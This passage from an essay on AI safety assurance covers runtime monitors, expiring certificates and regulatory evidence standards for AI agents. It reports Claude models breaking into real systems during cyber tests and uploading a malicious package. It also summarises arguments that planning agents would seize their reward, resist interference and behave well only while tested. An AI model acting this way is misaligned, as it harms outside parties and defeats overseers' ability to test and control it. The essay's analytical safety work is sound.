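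Assuring the whole system also requires more assumptions, about the bank, the staff and the suppliers. Bloomfield and Rushby write in their longer 2024 report that stating assumptions about the environment is often among the most difficult and error-prone parts of systems engineering. But the company depends on the bank and the staff whether or not anyone writes those assumptions down.

### Checking assumptions while the system runs

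A monitor can check some assumptions during operation. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, derives these checks from the verified model. The model specifies which states can follow which, and the monitor checks whether each new observation could follow the last state. The proof still applies unless the monitor detects a change that the model doesn't allow, which means the real system has departed from the model.

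When the heated tank from the barrier certificate example is 20 degrees above room temperature, its next reading should be between 18 and 20. A reading of 21 means something is wrong, such as a faulty heater or a second heat source. The tank isn't dangerous until 25, so the monitor has detected the problem in time. If the temperature jumped straight to 26, the monitor would detect the problem too late.

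The company could compare the guard's stored total with the bank's records every night. A mismatch could reveal a memory fault, an unexpected fee, a forged order or a payment that bypassed the guard. By then the money has gone, but the company can limit the loss by keeping only a few days' spending in the account.

In the example with ten assumptions, about one lapses every ten years. If a yearly inspection finds and repairs each lapse, the average lapse lasts six months, and the proof fails to apply about 5% of the time. With daily checks, the proof fails to apply for an average of about 70 minutes a year. More frequent checks shorten the gaps in the guarantee but don't make it permanent, because assumptions still lapse at the same rate.

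These guarantees hold only while their assumptions do, so it makes sense to monitor the assumptions. Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitoring but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, which would be true if the guarantee were unconditional.

The right response to an alarm depends on the system. The guard can block all payments until someone investigates. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be dangerous, so the car needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state. The backup also relies on assumptions. For instance, turning off the tank's heater won't help if the extra heat comes from somewhere else.

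Ammann's reply to critics describes a version of the Simplex architecture in which the system repeatedly checks whether the backup could still recover over about the next two steps. If the check fails, the backup takes over immediately. This avoids verifying the advanced controller over a long horizon, but each check still relies on the model and the backup.

No sensor can detect that the company's wishes have changed or that a mathematician has found a way to break a code. For assumptions like these, the fixed deployment period that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest is more useful. The system runs for a set time, then stops or enters a safe mode unless someone verifies it again. The guard could refuse payments after twelve months unless staff had reviewed its specification and cryptography. If they forgot, purchases would stop, but the budget would not depend on an assumption that nobody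 had checked for years.

### Two assumptions put to the test in 2026

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

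A proof that the tests couldn't affect outsiders would have assumed, wrongly, that the test network was isolated. A simple check before each test might have exposed the error. A program inside the environment would try to reach an outside address, and the test would go ahead only if the program failed. The models' own judgement was not an independent safeguard, because their instructions repeated the false assumption and so gave them a reason to treat real targets as part of the exercise.

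Much of cryptography relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, although nobody has proved that they are hard. Some of these problems involve structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack, found by a Claude model, on some of these lattice problems (The Record, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, December 2026). Three companion papers support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The attack needs a quantum computer, and its running time grows far more slowly than exponentially as the problems get larger. The Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that it doesn't break the lattice-based US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, November 2026). The group expects the attack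 to improve, but advises organisations to keep moving to cryptography designed to resist quantum computers.

If the bank accepts any order with the guard's signature, an attacker who can forge that signature can spend the company's money without the guard seeing the order. Confidence in a signature scheme can recover after a scare, but anyone can keep using a published attack. AI systems that search for attacks may also make cryptographic assumptions fail sooner than in the past.

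A guard that nobody can change would be stuck with its signature scheme even after the scheme was broken. If the company wants the guard to outlast its cryptography, it has to make the scheme replaceable. It then has to protect the replacement procedure, because an attacker could use it to install a scheme whose signatures they can forge.

### When proofs become cheap

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

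People can accept a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading every line if they trust the checker and someone confirms that the theorem it checked is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what that hypothesis means, but people have not agreed on what "the agent buys responsibly" means.

Proofs that take little effort to produce would still help a great deal with software. AI could extend proofs to the code that handles networks and disks, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs. Engineers could redo a proof after every update instead of arguing that the old one still applies. They could also test specifications more thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables parts of a program and checks whether the program still passes verification. If it does, the specification may be missing a requirement. If proofs took little effort,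 engineers could run this test on every function in a large system.

Specifications are still slow to understand. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week's work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proof gets easier, and the programme funds tools that help people examine both. AI can help by finding surprising cases that a specification permits, but people still have to decide whether to allow them.

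AI-written programs make this review more important. In explaining its change of plan, ARIA points out that a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But the checker can enforce only what the specification requires. If the specification doesn't say that each invoice should be paid only once, a program that pays every invoice twice can still have a valid proof.

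Other assumptions require inspection rather than proof. Someone has to test the memory, review the network connections and make sure no one has given the agent a credit card. If easy proofs removed five of the ten assumptions in the earlier example, the half-life would double to about 14 years, but the company would still have to check the other five for as long as the agent ran.

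## What can regulators demand as proof of safety?

A regulator has to decide what evidence of safety to demand from many companies, and how long to accept it. In spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, Kevin Hassett, director of the US National Economic Council, said the government might issue an order to keep future models with major security implications from the public until they were "proven safe". The order that followed in June only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

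"Proven safe" could refer to any of four kinds of evidence:

- A *property*: the system never does a certain thing, on any run.
- A *rate*: failures stay below a stated frequency.
- A *process*: the developer took certain steps, such as testing each new version.
- A *document*: the developer published what it has found or intends to do.

An invariant proof establishes a property. Most safety law settles for the other three.

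### Numerical targets in aviation and industry

Regulators of large aircraft require any failure that would cause a catastrophe to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration explains the figure in advisory circular AC 25.1309. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore aimed for less than one accident from system failures per ten million hours. They assumed an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the target among them.

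This target limits the risk of an accident in each flight hour, not the total number of accidents. If all 100 kinds of failure happened as often as the rule allows, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have about five such accidents every year for as long as it flew.

The same rule also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers can check this by examining the design. They calculate the rate of catastrophic failures from the known failure rates of parts, because no test could run long enough to measure it.

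For software, aviation authorities accept compliance with a standard called DO-178C instead of asking for a failure rate. The standard sets objectives for how developers specify, review and test their programs, and the most critical software has to meet 71 of them. So even in aviation, regulators replace the numerical target with a process standard for the component that most resembles an AI model.

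IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, makes a similar division. It sets a range of permitted hardware failure rates for each of its four safety integrity levels and prescribes development methods for software. At the top three levels, it advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

The standard also makes explicit how a failure rate depends on inspection. Take an emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant, which may develop a fault that nobody notices until the next full test. If such faults occur at a rate λ per hour and staff test the system every T hours, the average chance that it fails when needed is about

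λT/2

With one hidden fault per million hours on average, the result depends on how often staff test the system:

| Time between tests | Chance of failure when needed | Highest level this rate allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.04% | 3 |
| 1 year | 0.4% | 2 |
| 10 years | 4% | 1 |

The hardware is the same in every row. A certificate that gave the rate without the test schedule would mean very little, as would a proof whose assumptions could lapse without anyone noticing.

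### Systems that change after approval

A medical device that keeps learning would normally need a new approval for each significant change. Since 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. In its guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking another approval.

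Suppose a program that looks for tumours in scans has such a plan. The manufacturer may retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as the program still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a reserved set of test images. Adding a new disease would fall outside the plan and need a new submission. The FDA is in effect approving a gate, with the strengths and weaknesses of any gate based on tests. For example, if the manufacturer reuses the same test images for every version, it may end up with a program that does well on those images and worse on others.

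The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to assess each system before selling it and again after any substantial modification. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. Providers must also collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime.

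When an outside body certifies a system, the certificate lasts at most four years, or five if the AI is part of a product such as a lift or a toy. The provider can extend it only after a reassessment. But most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems may assess their own systems, so the time limit applies to few of them.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI built into products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. A purchasing agent for office supplies probably wouldn't count as high-risk under either timetable.

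### Safety frameworks and audits

American states have focused on the companies that train the largest models. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the 2025 law SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must review the framework at least once a year and justify any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, and may not make materially false statements about their compliance.

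An expert who had advised California praised the state's law for moving towards the principle of "trust but verify" (California Governor's Office, 2025). In practice, the law relies much more on trust than on verification. CSIS reports that legislators added a compulsory outside evaluation in July 2025 and then removed it, so developers only have to disclose how much they used outside evaluators.

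Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of frontier developers. Under the bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The audits begin in 2028. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

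NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that the Illinois audit checks whether a developer kept to its own framework, not whether the model is safe. Trade groups opposed even this, because certified auditors and agreed standards don't yet exist. NYU Stern replies that the 2028 start leaves time to develop them and that the law will create the demand, which seems right. The more serious problem is that auditors can't check vague commitments, such as a statement that the developer "may" consult outside experts, so a developer that promises very little will find it easiest to pass.

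The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the government judge whether the promises are good enough. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether they reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it.

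A standard that only requires a model's benefits to exceed its average costs can permit a high risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The average cost is $1 billion a year, far less than the benefits, so the model passes. If it stays in use for a century at the same risk, it has almost a 10% chance of causing the disaster. A more useful model could pass with an even higher risk.

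The bill handles changes over time better. The verifier must report at least every six months. If it concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, because of new information or a change to the model, it must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development or use. An emergency order would normally also cover fine-tuned versions of the model.

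Fathom, a group that supports the bill, likes that it doesn't write one testing method into law. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of one whose work fails in practice. But it may take a long time for a bad verifier's failures to show. Suppose a verifier approves ten models that each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. After five years, there is still a 60% chance that none of them has caused one. The government would therefore have to examine the verifier's methods as well as its record. The bill provides for this by making obsolete methods a reason to revoke a licence.

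Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and LegiScan lists it as pending before a House committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Proof of reasonable steps

Senate negotiators have discussed a different approach, a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Rozen reported on 11 September that their draft would create this duty (*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). Three days later, Rozen reported that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test the products (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

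Rozen couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable". Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had published no text. The draft would also let the government block the release of some models, subject to challenge in court, and stop states from enforcing some of their own laws. President Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new rules of this kind.

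A well-known test from American negligence law suggests what "reasonable" might mean. A precaution is reasonable to expect if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a guard costs 20,000 a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of losing 5 million. The expected saving is 50,000 a year, so a company that did without the guard would be careless. Proof of reasonable steps is therefore proof about the developer's conduct, and a careful developer could provide it and still release a system that later causes a disaster.

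For now, the main national commitments are voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed an accord with the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they have since agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
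- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The accord that Trump called "morally binding" sets no deadline for auditors to finish. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism to enforce the accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

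Two weeks before the accord, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for stronger measures. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), they argued that the government should set binding standards instead of letting companies write their own, and that independent audits should be compulsory.

The table classifies all these rules by the evidence they require.

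| Rule | Main demand | When someone must look again |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A rate; a property (no single failure is catastrophic); a process for software | When the design changes |
| IEC 61508 | A rate for hardware; a process for software | At each scheduled test |
| FDA change plans | A process | When a change falls outside the plan |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A process, with documents | After a substantial modification; within four or five years for outside certificates |
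| California SB 53 | A document | Yearly, and with each new or substantially modified model |
| Illinois SB 315 | A document, plus an audited process | Yearly, and with each new or substantially modified model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A process, judged by weighing risks against benefits | At least every six months |
| Senate draft | A process | When the commerce secretary asks |
| White House accord | A process | No fixed date for completing an audit |

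None of the AI rules requires proof that a system has a given property. The state laws and federal proposals also apply to the model's developer, not to the company that runs the purchasing agent, so that company could connect the agent to a bank account without showing anyone that the agent has a guard.

### The case for proof before deployment

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control an AI much more intelligent than its makers. Such a system might find a way around any safeguard that only seems strong, but it can't do what is mathematically impossible. An AI could find the proofs, and people would need to trust only the small program that checks them.

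In their proposal, hardware would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification. AI systems have now produced machine-checked proofs millions of lines long, so the objection that no AI could write the required proofs, which was reasonable in 2023, is much weaker.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that governments should require AI developers to show that the chance of a catastrophe is below a fixed maximum. Governments already set such limits for serious accidents at nuclear power stations. If the limit for AI were one in 100 million a year, humanity would have a 99.9999% chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe. Unlike the standard in the FRONTIER Act, this limit wouldn't loosen as models became more profitable.

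No developer could show by testing alone that it met such a limit, because by the rule of three the test would need 300 million years of operation without a catastrophe. The developer would have to argue from the system's design, as aircraft makers do, and the design would have to be simple enough to support the argument.

Testing has another weakness when the system can plan. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science* whose co-authors include Russell and Yoshua Bengio, consider agents that plan over long periods to maximise a reward. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have a reason to take control of its reward and prevent people from interfering. The article argues that tests can't clear such an agent:

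1. If the test gives the agent no real opportunity to escape human control, good behaviour doesn't show what it would do with one.
2. If the test does give it a real opportunity, the test itself is dangerous.
3. If the agent can tell that it is being tested, it can behave well until the test is over.

More tests don't help, because test conditions differ from deployment in the respect that matters. This is a stronger objection than the usual one about sample size. But it applies only if the agent has such goals and can recognise tests, and an ordinary purchasing agent that can't act outside its interface may meet neither condition. The article goes beyond demanding proof and proposes that governments control the resources needed to build sufficiently capable agents of this type and forbid developers to build them.

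The Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research organisation, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably. The statement doesn't require a proof, and scientists could base their agreement on other evidence.

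These proposals differ a lot in what evidence they would accept, but all put the burden of proof on the developer. This makes most sense when a failure could not be undone. Regulators can rely on recalls to deal with faulty toasters, but a recall would not work on an agent that had escaped control.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that nobody could meet the requirement. For most of the harms people care about, the main obstacle is not undecidability but that nobody can specify what it means for a general-purpose model to be harmless, so there is no precise claim to prove. A strict requirement would also keep out systems that reduce harm. If regulators had demanded proof that a driverless car would never injure anyone, Waymo's taxis, which have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, wouldn't be on the road.

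Supporters of requiring proof can answer that society can learn from even a terrible car crash and correct the fault. They want proof for systems whose first serious failure might leave no chance to do so. They can also point out that if only provable designs could enter the market, companies would invest more in designs that engineers can analyse. This argument is somewhat persuasive for narrow components, but nobody knows whether such a design exists for a general language model.

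Some supporters would go further and accept that nobody can currently meet the requirement. In their view, a developer that can't show its system won't escape control shouldn't deploy it, and a rule that prevents deployment is working as intended. Critics call this a disguised ban. That criticism doesn't apply to Cohen, Kolt and colleagues or to the October 2025 statement, because both openly call for a prohibition.

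Requiring a proof that no one can produce would also be a poor way to ban a system. Companies and governments would have strong reasons to settle for an easier proof, and the easiest way to get one is to weaken the property being proved. A regulator that wants to prohibit a type of system should name the type and the conditions for lifting the ban. Legislators can then debate the ban itself, and a developer can't get around it by proving a different property.

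Another objection is that requiring proof rewards developers for proving trivial properties. A developer might prove that its model always answers within a fixed number of steps, or that small changes to a test image don't alter its label, and then advertise the product as formally verified.

Supporters want the regulator to choose the property that companies must prove. ARI's letter makes the same point about standards in general, and NYU Stern wants states to set substantive requirements for safety frameworks. This prevents the most obvious evasion but leaves the hardest part of the work to the regulator. A company can prove that it meets a rule such as "no payment may exceed the authorised total", but a rule such as "the agent must act responsibly" leaves open what "responsibly" means.

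The last objection is that a law requiring proofs about models would draw engineers' effort away from the protections outside the model that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. A company might spend a year proving a minor fact about its agent's network while giving the agent a credit card with no spending limit.

But Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal also includes protection around the model, in the form of hardware that runs only approved programs. The objection is strong against a requirement to prove things about the model itself, but weak against a requirement to prove things about the components that limit it, because those proofs are part of making the whole system safe.

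What regulators can reasonably demand therefore depends on the harm. If a small component can prevent the harm and officials can state the requirement exactly, a regulator can reasonably insist on proof. If the harm is limited and repairable, statistical evidence and monitoring are usually enough, and waiting for proof would do more harm than good. If the harm is irreparable and no component can reliably block it, neither testing nor proof can currently provide the evidence a regulator needs, so a government has to choose between forbidding the system and accepting a risk that nobody can measure well.

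### When a certificate should expire

A regulator can end a certificate on a set date, after an event or when new evidence appears. Dates are best for assumptions that may stop being true without anyone noticing. Events, such as a new model or a new supplier of payment services, suit changes that the company makes itself. New evidence, such as an alarm from a monitor, can end a certificate before its expiry date, even if the company has given no warning. The FRONTIER Act combines all three, although a withdrawn finding would lead to a report and corrections and would not by itself stop the model.

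The formula from IEC 61508 gives a rough way to choose the date. Suppose an assumption has a 2% chance of becoming false in any year, and the regulator wants it to be false no more than 0.1% of the time. The company would then need to check the assumption about every five weeks, or use a design that doesn't depend on it.

Certificates that expire work only if the regulator is prepared to refuse renewal. By the time a certificate runs out, a hospital may depend so heavily on its AI purchasing agent that switching it off would harm patients, and the regulator will be under pressure to renew regardless of what the inspection finds. The certificate could require the hospital to run its purchasing without the agent for a few days each year, to show that refusing renewal is a realistic option.

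A renewal should also repeat the inspection, because another year without incidents is only weak evidence against a fault that would appear once in a century.

### Five demands a regulator might make

No company can prove that an agent will never cause harm, because nobody can turn "never cause harm" into a statement that could be proved. Regulators should instead set requirements about particular harms, and should be suspicious of any company that claims to have the general proof.

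A regulator could demand proof that the agent causes a serious loss less than once in a billion orders, but testing can't provide it. The test would require about three billion orders without a serious loss, which would take a company more than 8,000 years at 1,000 orders a day.

The meaning of "serious loss" determines whether any other evidence would do. If it means paying out more than 1,000 in total, the guard's proof covers it, and the company only has to show that the proof's assumptions hold. If it includes a hospital running out of a drug because the agent forgot to order it, the guard doesn't prevent that, and the company can't support the claim. The regulator should then ask for a higher rate that the company can measure, and require a separate protection, such as a staff member who checks the stock of essential drugs each morning. A certificate based on the guard could last a year,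 but one based on measured performance should end whenever the company changes the model.

A regulator can demand that the company show its email filter misses at most one in 1,000 messages containing bank details. The company can meet this demand by testing the filter on 3,000 realistic examples of such messages without a miss, then keeping a running score of the evidence once the filter is in use. The certificate should expire when the company changes the filter or the model that writes the emails. Otherwise, it should expire after about six months, because the mix of messages changes over time.

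The regulator should also work out how many failures the limit permits. If the agent writes ten such emails a day, a filter that just meets the standard will let through between three and four a year. If that is unacceptable, the regulator should instead demand that the agent have no access to bank details, which engineers can verify by examining the system.

Regulators cannot get proof that no future update will make a language model agent less safe. They can still get something useful by approving a check that each update must pass before release, for a limited number of updates. The FDA approves checks of this kind in its change plans.

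Suppose a certificate covers 20 updates and allows a 1% total risk that the gate accepts a filter with a miss rate above one in 1,000. Split evenly, that gives each update a 0.05% chance of wrongly passing. To meet that limit, the filter must catch all of about 7,600 fresh test messages at each update, compared with 3,000 for ordinary 95% confidence. After 20 updates, the company has to apply again, and the regulator can check whether the test messages still resemble real ones. But each new certificate allows another 1% risk, so repeated renewals don't amount to a permanent guarantee.

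*Prove that no payment bypasses the guard, and renew the assumptions yearly.* The company can meet this demand, using different evidence for its two parts. A proof can show that the guard never signs an order that would take the total above 1,000, and that no other program on the machine can use the signing key. It can't show how the bank behaves. For that, the regulator needs inspection:

- The bank confirms in writing that it accepts only orders signed by the guard, and that the account has no cards, overdraft or direct debits.
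- An independent tester tries to pay through every other route, including by asking staff to do it.
- An accountant compares the guard's stored total with the bank's records.

The yearly inspection is necessary even if the company compares the records every night, because a forgotten credit card that nobody has used leaves no trace in the bank's records. Only someone who looks for other routes will find it.

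The proof doesn't expire, but it covers only one version of the guard. Any change to that program should immediately suspend the certificate until the company has proved the new version. The company can replace the agent's model without a new certificate if the new model has no more access than the old one. The inspection of the assumptions should expire after a year, or immediately if the company changes banks, opens another account or finds a payment that the guard didn't sign. If the company misses the renewal date, the guard should refuse payments until an inspector has checked the assumptions again.
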